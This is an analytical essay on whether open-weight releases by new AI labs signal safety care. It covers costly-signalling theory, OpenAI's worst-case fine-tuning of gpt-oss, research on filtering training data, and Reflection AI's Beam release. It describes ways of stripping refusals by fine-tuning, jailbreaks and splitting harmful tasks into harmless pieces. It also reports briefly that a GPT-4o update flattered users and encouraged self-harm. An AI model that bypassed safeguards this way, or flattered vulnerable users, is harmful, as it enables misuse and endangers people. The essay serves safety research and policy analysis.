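# Open-weight releases by new AI labs as evidence about their safety practice

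## What an open-weight release is and how it can serve as a signal

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it responds to a given input. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is for practical purposes a very big file of weights. The weights of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model from late 2024, take up about 1.3 terabytes. Anyone with the file and the hardware to run it can use or alter the model without going through its maker.

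The developers of many of the best-known commercial models instead keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through an application programming interface (API). Customers can send text to the model and receive its answers, but they can't download the weights.

Since 2023, several new AI labs have published the weights of at least some of their models. These labs have short histories, and outsiders cannot see how they test models or decide whether to release them. So people treat the releases as evidence of how much a lab cares about safety, and they come to opposite conclusions.

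### One request, two ways of reaching a model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program that locks the files on other people's computers and demands payment. If the model is hosted, the request goes to the provider's servers, where a filter may catch it before the model processes it. The model has probably also gone through refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, so it refuses. If the user tries twenty rewordings and one gets through, a second filter may still block the answer, and the provider has a log of the attempts and can close the account. These are all safeguards, meaning measures meant to stop a model being used for harm, whether the lab trains them into the model or runs them around it.

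When someone downloads an open-weight model and makes a request it was trained to refuse, the model may still refuse at first, because refusal training adjusts the weights themselves. But the download does not include the filters, logs and user accounts of a hosted service. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, and that data can consist of examples in which it complies. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes weights itself, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals are therefore not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. A lab that regrets a release also cannot recall the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes whatever a lab does before release more important.

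Many people who can download a large model's weights can't afford the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the graphics processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, not including servers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has about seven times as many parameters. But people can rent such hardware by the hour, and smaller models run on a personal computer.

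There are also arrangements in between. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor their use and withdraw access. Scientists often find this too restrictive. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that most of the studies it assessed that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights. A lab can also widen access in steps, called a staged release, from a few vetted users to the public and possibly to open weights. The standard example, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in instalments in 2019.

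A lab usually describes its model in a model card, a document published alongside the model that often reports safety tests. For open weights, the most informative of these is a worst-case test, in which the lab measures how dangerous its model would be with the safeguards removed, typically by fine-tuning a copy to comply with every request. Some labs also publish a frontier safety framework, a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

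Even if the worst-case test shows that the stripped model can give real help with the file-locking program, whether the release makes the world more dangerous depends on what the same person could have used instead. The risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools is called its marginal risk. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* credits Kapoor and colleagues with the argument that an open model's risk has to be measured against its substitutes. The result depends on which substitute is chosen, since a model may add a good deal to what a search engine offers but nothing to what other downloadable models offer.

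### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", and CSET has complained that using the terms interchangeably causes confusion. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the long-standing definition of open-source software, set a stricter test for AI in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot lawfully share, but must still describe it.

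Publishing only the weights falls well short of this definition. Outsiders can run and probe the model, but they cannot check what went into it. A model is also not open source by this definition if its licence bars some uses or requires some users to get permission first, even though anybody can download it.

### Five new labs and two readings of what they do

The new labs are those founded in 2023 or later, and the cases come from five of them. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023; it has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026 and now trades as SpaceXSI. Moonshot AI started in Beijing in March 2023, and Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in March 2024 (Çıtak, 2025, *Ex-DeepMind stars raise $2B for a new US open-source AI giant*). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started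 Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco in February 2025.

Publishing weights can be seen as a form of accountability, because anybody can then examine the model, test the lab's claims about it and correct the lab's mistakes. Thinking Machines argues that open weights make a developer's assumptions and biases "inspectable and revisable", and the Open Source Initiative lists accountability and faster safety research among the benefits of fully open systems.

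The other reading is that a lab that publishes weights permanently abandons its safeguards, including filters, logs and the power to cut users off. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) objects that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, though nobody has shown that the conditions for safe release are in place.

### When an act tells outsiders something

Both readings treat a release as a signal, an observable act from which outsiders infer something they cannot see, in this case how careful a lab is. A careful lab here means one that finds out what harm people could do with its model and would withhold the model if that harm were serious enough.

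An open-weight release can be a signal even if the lab doesn't intend it as one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) separates "natural" signals, which organisations give off through their ordinary activities, from "artificial" ones, such as agreeing to use model cards or allow audits. Publishing weights can be either. A lab might do it to win customers, to recruit, or because its founders believe in it, and outsiders will still draw conclusions about safety.

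Whatever a lab's motive, an act is evidence about its safety practice only if careful and careless labs perform it at different rates. Every AI lab has a website, so having one is not evidence of care. The rates usually differ because the act is harder or more expensive for one kind of lab than the other. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but education is harder for less able people, so fewer of them complete it. A degree is therefore evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Similarly, a costly signal of safety is credible because sending it is harder or more expensive for a careless lab than for a careful one.

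*Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published in October 2023, brought this idea into AI policy. It sorts costly signals into four kinds, taken from research on how states convince each other that they mean what they say. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, had derived the four kinds by asking whether the sender incurs a cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterward.

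| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the amount? | Example for AI, from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, at once or in a stream | No | Continuing verification; accounting for chip use in data centres |
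| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, a sender that follows through gets some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

A lab that adopts a frontier safety framework is trying to tie its own hands, which works to the extent that somebody would notice a breach and penalise the lab for it. Money paid to outside testers before a release is a sunk cost. One of the report's case studies concerns private companies, and the instalment cost there is lost revenue. Anthropic earned credit by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar, giving up what it might have earned in the meantime. Helen Toner, one of the report's co-authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Axios (2023) noted media reports that the report was a source of tension between the board and the chief executive, Sam Altman, before his brief removal that November.

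A signal's credibility depends on the size of its cost as well as the kind. Quek gave 1,707 American adults a story in which one country threatens another with war, varied the threat's cost to the sender on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked how likely the sender was to carry it out. For tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 10 made it more believable. Only reducible costs made it more believable even when low. The experiment did not test whether people were right to believe the threat.

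Even a costly signal does not demonstrate sincerity if insincere actors are equally willing to send it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this point about states. A government that secretly plans aggression gains at least as much from looking peaceful as a peaceful one does, so it will accept the same sunk costs and wait. The same problem applies to open weights. Publishing them can be expensive, because rival firms may host the model and take customers the lab could have charged, and that loss continues whatever the lab does next. But a reckless lab loses those customers just as a careful one does, so the lost revenue shows that the lab wanted something enough to give up money for it, but not whether safety was part of the reason.

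Patell and Guest also point out that a sender can change after sending a signal. Governments replace their personnel, and the people who stay change their aims. Companies change too, so a release that was good evidence about a lab in one year may be poor evidence about it under a new owner.

### The same reasoning in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 careful labs and 100 careless ones, so the odds that a given lab is careful are 1:1 before anyone looks at what it has done. Suppose also that 30% of the careful labs and 60% of the careless ones publish weights, and that among the labs that do, 50% of the careful and 5% of the careless also publish a worst-case test.

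| Labs | Careful | Careless | Odds that such a lab is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs | 100 | 100 | 1:1 |
| Publish weights | 30 | 60 | 1:2 |
| Publish weights and a worst-case test | 15 | 3 | 5:1 |
| Publish weights without such a test | 15 | 57 | about 1:4 |

The table updates the odds that a lab is careful by multiplying them by the share of careful labs that perform an act, divided by the share of careless labs that do. Releasing weights halves the odds (30/60). Publishing a test multiplies them by ten (50/5), which raises odds of 1:2 to 5:1, a probability of about 83%. In the last row, the absence of a test counts against a lab because careful labs are more likely to publish one.

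The two readings of an open-weight release differ on the first factor. Someone who sees publication as accountability would swap the percentages, with 60% of careful labs publishing and 30% of careless ones. The release would then raise the odds to 2:1, and the test would raise them to 20:1. If both kinds of lab publish weights at the same rate, say 45%, the factor is 1, the odds stay at 1:1, and an outsider learns nothing from the release. The test, with the same figures as before, would still move the odds to 10:1. So in this example, two people who disagree about what publishing weights means would both end up trusting the lab that published the test.

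Nobody has measured these rates, and five labs are too few to estimate them from. The nearest evidence is about disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a scorecard on how much AI developers reveal about their models, found that developers who publish the weights of their flagship model tend to score higher, and each edition's top scorer was such a developer. Yet Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, perhaps the three most prominent open developers of 2025, all scored in the bottom half. A release is therefore weak evidence even of a particular company's transparency, which has an obvious connection with open weights.

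The factor for the test can also shrink. If customers or governments come to expect a worst-case test with every release, careless labs will produce one routinely. If 40% of them do so instead of 5%, the test raises the odds that the lab is careful only from 1:2 to 5:8, so the lab is still more likely careless than careful. Outsiders would then have to read the test and judge whether the lab had seriously tried to make its model do harm.

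## What a lab gives up when it publishes weights, and how that has been tested

To judge whether a worst-case test was serious, readers need to know which protections the lab was about to lose. A hosted model typically has seven: refusal training, a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider puts before every conversation), filters on requests and answers, logs, account bans, the option of withdrawing the model, and patches after release. All but refusal training depend on the provider hosting the model.

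| Safeguard | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines many harmful requests | Comes with the download, but users can remove it |
| System prompt | The provider writes it | Whoever runs the model writes it, or leaves it out |
| Input and output filters | The provider screens requests and answers | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
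| Logging | The provider can spot patterns of abuse | The lab sees nothing |
| Account bans | The provider can cut a user off | There are no accounts |
| Withdrawal | The provider can take the model offline | Existing copies keep working |
| Later patches | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who download the new version |

A lab can also offer its open model on its own servers, where users still get all seven, but someone who wants to do harm can download the model instead.

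Users who want a model without refusals often don't have to fine-tune one themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Users can also weaken a model's safety training without meaning to when they fine-tune it, according to *Beyond the Binary*, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may end up with one that refuses less than the original.

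A lab can publish a filter along with the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese lab Z.AI, notes that anyone with the weights can trivially bypass such a filter. It still recommends including one, to prevent some accidental misuse and give honest developers something to build on.

The ability to withdraw a model is harder to replace. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published four months later. People were downloading it over three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If evaluators had found the same faults in that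 model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch to it.

Tse and colleagues conclude that a developer should set lower capability limits for open-weight models. Filters and bans reduce the risk of a hosted model, so a capability that is acceptable behind an API may be too dangerous to publish.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before August 2025, labs that published weights usually estimated a model's potential for harm by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out that this measures only the version the lab releases, while a determined attacker would use an altered one. OpenAI was then preparing to publish gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version. Because gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end graphics processor, hardware requirements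 would not keep many people from using it.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. One altered copy refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They trained other copies further to make them as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release any of them.

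They measured these copies against OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. The researchers did not fine-tune the model for self-improvement because they judged it far from High there and thought extra training unlikely to change that.

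They also made comparisons with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High, and with three models anyone could download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, removing the model's refusals made a large difference on some tests. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy beat the expert baseline. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the altered copy remained below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness. The altered copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and trailed it on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests, on which the altered copy did about as well as o3 on average.

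Among the downloadable models, the altered copy generally scored highest, though usually by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit laboratory knowledge, the practical know-how that is rarely written down, and scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's model on protocols. Its lead over all three other models was statistically clear only on a new troubleshooting test.

The gains in hacking were smaller. The researchers trained a copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems, and it barely improved. All versions of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. One reason is that the original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. The scores also reflect the models available at the time. According to Thinking Machines,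 Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered copies did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI defends publishing the weights by arguing that the model stayed below that threshold and did not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say there may be a small increase in biology capability.

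The test's shortcuts could bias that conclusion in either direction. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they also used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. A real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, so their "worst case" is only the worst that one competent team achieved.

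Wallace and colleagues themselves raise a deeper problem with comparing a model to its rivals. If every lab shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of releases can bring open models to High without any single release looking like a big step. The starting point was already high in some areas. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of the estimated level of human experts on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

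OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise the method before release. One of them, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. This was less than an independent audit, because OpenAI kept the scope narrow, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. But an appendix to the model card lists the outside recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt as well as those it did. That list is useful evidence of care, since a lab that wanted only to appear careful would have little reason to publish advice it had turned down.

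### Who has run the test since

Labs were slow at first to adopt such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most-downloaded open models from ten organisations, all released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a reported test of an altered model. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard the survey looked for. A lab may take precautions it doesn't document, but outsiders can't give it credit for them.

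In 2026, before publishing the weights of its Inkling models, Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies of them to comply with harmful requests, using a framework it credits to OpenAI. Meta ran a lighter test on Code World Model, its 32-billion-parameter programming model. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the model with three open ones and finds it at or below their level in hacking and biology. Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but it said it intended to explore the method in future.

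That assumption is hard to defend because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and upload the result for everyone, so unskilled users don't need to alter it themselves. Meta's conclusion may still be right, since its model was fairly small and did not stand out on any of the tests for dangerous capabilities. But those tests don't show what an altered copy could do. One of the three models Meta used for comparison was gpt-oss-120b, whose own release had been justified partly by comparisons with earlier open models.

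Z.AI's GLM-4.5 documentation mentioned none of the surveyed safeguards. The lab has since co-written a framework that treats worst-case testing as a necessary step before open release, and in August 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API. It published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations.

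### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A lab can't screen users' requests once it has published a model's weights, but it can control the training data beforehand. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Refusal training comes afterwards and leaves that knowledge largely in place, so removing the refusals makes it accessible again. Data filtering removes dangerous documents before pretraining starts.

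In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of it.

Their filter had two stages. The first flagged about 8% of documents, those containing at least two terms from a list. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then restore harmless documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For most of the training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, including many harmless ones.

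The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning matched the unfiltered model's.

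The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

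The filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence they tried worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The researchers add that the danger is probably limited, since a person who has found the right passage can read it without a model.

Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. It did little to reduce tendencies such as producing toxic text, perhaps because a model can learn those from almost anywhere, whereas precise scientific facts appear in few documents. Training on deliberately false biology was meant to go further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores instead.

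Even where filtering works, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that an attacker's main obstacle is getting good data to fine-tune on, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise. Nobody has measured how hard that data would be to get.

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but found a much smaller effect. It cut several biology datasets roughly in half and compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. With the refusals trained out of both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The effect may have been smaller because OpenAI halved the datasets instead of removing them. It is hard to be sure because, as Casper and colleagues note, model cards often don't say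 how much data a lab removed. Outsiders can therefore learn very little about a lab from a model card that mentions filtered training data but doesn't give the amount removed and a test of the effect.

Work in 2026 has mostly strengthened the case for filtering training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model filtered this way was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are larger.

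The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. This is evidence against the objection that a model must know about a danger to refuse requests about it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and trained the model against medical text at intervals during pretraining. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the model's grasp of medical writing as after filtering alone. Filtering is already the usual safeguard in biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. But according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), how well filtering resists tampering in such models was an open question.

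All of these language models are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has roughly 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Thinking Machines is interested in filtering but warns that a sufficiently capable model might use general reasoning to work out what the filter removed. The experiments so far can't rule this out, because their models were not capable enough to test it.

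### What is still missing

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release. Some concern the tests that labs and researchers rely on. People who propose a tamper-resistant safeguard often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but when others attack the same kind of safeguard, it lasts several hundred steps at best. Data filtering has done better, but the long-lasting results in *Deep Ignorance* also come from the team that built the filter.

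Most such tests use fine-tuning, but there are several other ways to change a model, and researchers don't yet know which of them a worst-case test has to cover. There is also no standard measure of how much effort an attack took. Thinking Machines asks for research on how safeguards decay as an attacker uses more time, data or effort in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*. Until this is known, a lab can report that its altered model stayed below a threshold, but not how much more work would have taken the model over it.

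A lab also has few good options between hosting a model and publishing it. It could release most of the weights and keep a small part on its servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. It could publish the model in encrypted form and keep the ability to encrypt the inputs, but practical methods for this handle only tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion. After release, common modifications such as fine-tuning can make the watermarks that would identify a model's output undetectable.

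Companies have little incentive to pay for research on such safeguards, because they can expect only partial protection and most of the benefits go to others. Casper and colleagues also find that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing. This weakens the argument that publishing weights makes a lab accountable, because that argument assumes outsiders are free to look for faults.

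### Hosted safeguards fail too

Safeguards can be unreliable even when the weights are private. Rathi and Radford report that jailbreaks, or prompts written to get past safeguards, have bypassed even the filters around models available only through an API, and that these prompts took little effort to find. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safety training.

In OpenAI's own test, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that had no refusals. They used this version as an upper estimate of what a determined user could get out of the hosted product by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. For a skilled and patient attacker, then, the difference between an open model and a hosted one is smaller than a list of safeguards suggests.

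The provider of a hosted model can still respond to an attack, but only after discovering it. Tse and colleagues observe that providers see little of what their customers do with the answers.

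## Reflection AI: the promise of an American open lab and the release of Beam

Reflection AI, a start-up based in New York, has argued since October 2025 that outside scrutiny of a model matters more than control over it, which may be reasonable if hosting a model gives only partial protection. A year later, it published the weights of its first large language model, Beam. Outsiders can compare the company's public promises with its safety work, which it has documented at length.

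### From coding agents to an open lab

Reflection spent its first year and a half on coding agents, programs that use a language model to do programming work in many steps. Its first product, Asimov, came out in 2025 and helped engineers understand large codebases. Several agents searched the code, the design documents and the team's discussions, and another combined what they found. According to Chowdhery, in *RL for Autonomous Coding*, that version of Asimov ran on other companies' models.

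The newsletter Turing Post found no mention of openness in the investor Lightspeed's March 2025 announcement of Reflection's funding round. By October 2025, when Reflection raised $2 billion, it was presenting itself as "America's open frontier AI lab". Ioannis Antonoglou, its chief technology officer, gave Turing Post a technical reason for the change. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, needs a very strong model to start from, and Antonoglou did not think Meta's Llama 4 was strong enough. This explains why Reflection wanted a better base model, but not why it would make its own model freely available.

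Reflection promised its first model for early 2026 and missed the date. In August the forecasting service FutureSearch still found no public model, and its median estimate for the release was 25 January 2027. Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026, gave selected users early access through a waitlist, and published the weights on 16 October.

The delay is weak evidence of caution, because training a first large model is hard and Reflection signed its big computing deals only that summer, including one worth $6.3 billion with SpaceX, the owner of xAI. The eleven days between announcement and release are more relevant. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 6 October that Beam was still in final red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Reflection had therefore publicly scheduled the release of the weights for October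 before it had finished testing. A lab can do that and still be ready to cancel, but cancelling is more embarrassing once customers are waiting.

### The case for openness, and the pledge that came with it

In its October 2025 announcement, Reflection made a safety argument as well as a commercial one. It rejected "security through obscurity", the idea that a system is safer if outsiders can't see how it works, and favoured open science, which lets more people look for flaws. The company also acknowledged that making capable models available to everyone creates risks, and it pledged to invest in evaluations, protections against misuse, and standards for responsible deployment.

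On its website, Reflection AI compares its approach to the internet and Linux, and says openness keeps the power of superintelligence from being "captured by a few". This argument is about who holds power, and someone could accept it and still think that open weights make misuse easier. The argument about flaws bears more directly on safety.

The comparison with Linux only partly supports that claim. A security hole in Linux puts the people running it at risk, so they have good reason to install the fix. The same is true of some faults in a language model, such as a tendency to obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. But if the fault is that the model will help someone plan an attack, a person who wants that help has no reason to install a safer version. If more people examined the weights, they would find both kinds of fault, but this would mostly help fix the first.

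| What Reflection promised | What it delivered with Beam | What is missing or late |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations (October 2025) | Tests in four areas of severe risk, tests of refusals, and work by outside testers | Its own tests behind the four risk ratings include no copy with the refusals trained out |
| Protections against misuse (October 2025) | Refusal training and some filtering of the training data | Users can remove the refusals, and Reflection gives no figures for how much harmful material it filtered out |
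| Deployment standards (October 2025) | The Open Safety Framework, which rates each model's risk | The rating Beam received depends on comparison with other open models |
| Safety results alongside the weights (October 2026) | A long technical report | The report dates from November, after the weights |
| Open-source safety tests (October 2026) | Tools for measuring how customising Beam affects its guardrails | The main test suite was still to come when the technical report appeared |

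An earlier version of the technical report may have circulated with the weights. But the list of what Reflection put out on 16 October in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) includes no safety report or model card. It includes several compressed versions of the weights, code templates for fine-tuning, ready-made settings for running the model, and the measuring tools. If there was no earlier version, anyone who downloaded Beam in its first two weeks had to rely on the company's own word about safety. Outsiders also had no chance to criticise the evidence while Reflection could still have changed its mind.

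The fine-tuning templates help honest developers adapt Beam, but they also save effort for anyone who wants to train its refusals away. This probably adds little risk, since the necessary methods are widely known. Publishing the measuring tools with the templates is sensible, because a company can use the tools to check whether it has accidentally weakened Beam's safeguards.

### How capable Beam is

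Beam has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 23 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec reports its scores on two tests of practical computer work. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Beam scored 80.1, just behind Z.AI's GLM-5.2 (81.0) and well behind Kimi K3 (88.3) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (90.6). On DeepSWE, a programming test, it scored 44.4, slightly ahead of GLM-5.2 but almost 30 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

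So Beam was not the most capable model available to download when it came out. This matters a great deal for its marginal risk, because someone looking for the strongest help with a cyberattack already had better choices, and withholding Beam would not have removed them.

The cost of running a model also affects who can misuse it. Reflection's main selling point is that Beam reasons about as well as GLM-5.2 with a third to a quarter of the computation. Pogorelec cautions that this figure comes from a rough formula, which multiplies twice the number of active parameters by the average number of tokens a model writes and leaves out several real costs. Beam is also still far too big for an ordinary computer. But if the claim is even roughly right, Beam makes the same level of ability cheaper for everyone, including malicious users. Reflection mostly compares scores in its marginal-risk argument,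 which would be stronger if it also compared the cost of getting the same result on each model.

### The licence, and what stays closed

Reflection published Beam under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the model and doesn't forbid harmful uses. One day earlier, Meta had released a larger model, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, on stricter terms. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that products built on Meta's model must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open", and that a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model as a service.

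Meta's conditions protect its brand and revenue but don't screen for dangerous users, so its stricter licence isn't evidence that Meta is more careful. Reflection's licence lets a large cloud provider host Beam without paying Reflection, but a careless lab could give up that revenue too.

Beam's permissive licence isn't enough to make it open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also covers training code and data. Reflection describes the training data at length in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) but does not release it. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, counting repeats. About 35% came from English web pages, 35% from code and 24% from science, mathematics and other technical material. The web pages came from outside suppliers and from Common Crawl, a public archive, and Reflection processed them with its own private software. Outsiders can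 therefore learn what kinds of text Beam was trained on but can't search that text for dangerous material.

This limits the "more eyes" argument, because filtering the training data is the safeguard most likely to survive once the weights are public. Reflection says it filtered out pornography and sensitive personal information, as well as malware source code, collections of exploits and similar cybersecurity material. It mentions no equivalent filter for biology in its account of pretraining, but says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. It doesn't report how much harmful material it removed or how the model compares with an unfiltered one.

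### What Reflection tested

Reflection rates its models under its own frontier safety framework, the Open Safety Framework, which covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It rated Beam "Limited" in all four. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this means that the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence or materially expand the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose.

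Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open models on biology tests, most of them from SecureBio. The expert scores in the table come from specialists, who answered only questions in their own field on several of the tests.

| Test | Subject | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 | Best score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory knowledge | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
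| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61% | 1st | 61% (Beam) | 31% |

Beam came first on the test most closely related to biological weapons, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Its lead was negligible, with five models scoring between 60% and 61%. Beam came eleventh on each of two other tests, in which models worked on DNA design tasks using software tools. These scores support Reflection's claim that Beam falls within the range of existing open models.

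They also show how much the claim depends on that range. All thirteen models beat the experts' score on the pathogen test, most of them by a wide margin. Under the definition of "Limited", a model can outperform specialists on questions about handling dangerous viruses and still get the lowest level of concern, as long as other labs have already published models that do as well. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem about gpt-oss, and it is more serious now because the comparison models have improved so much.

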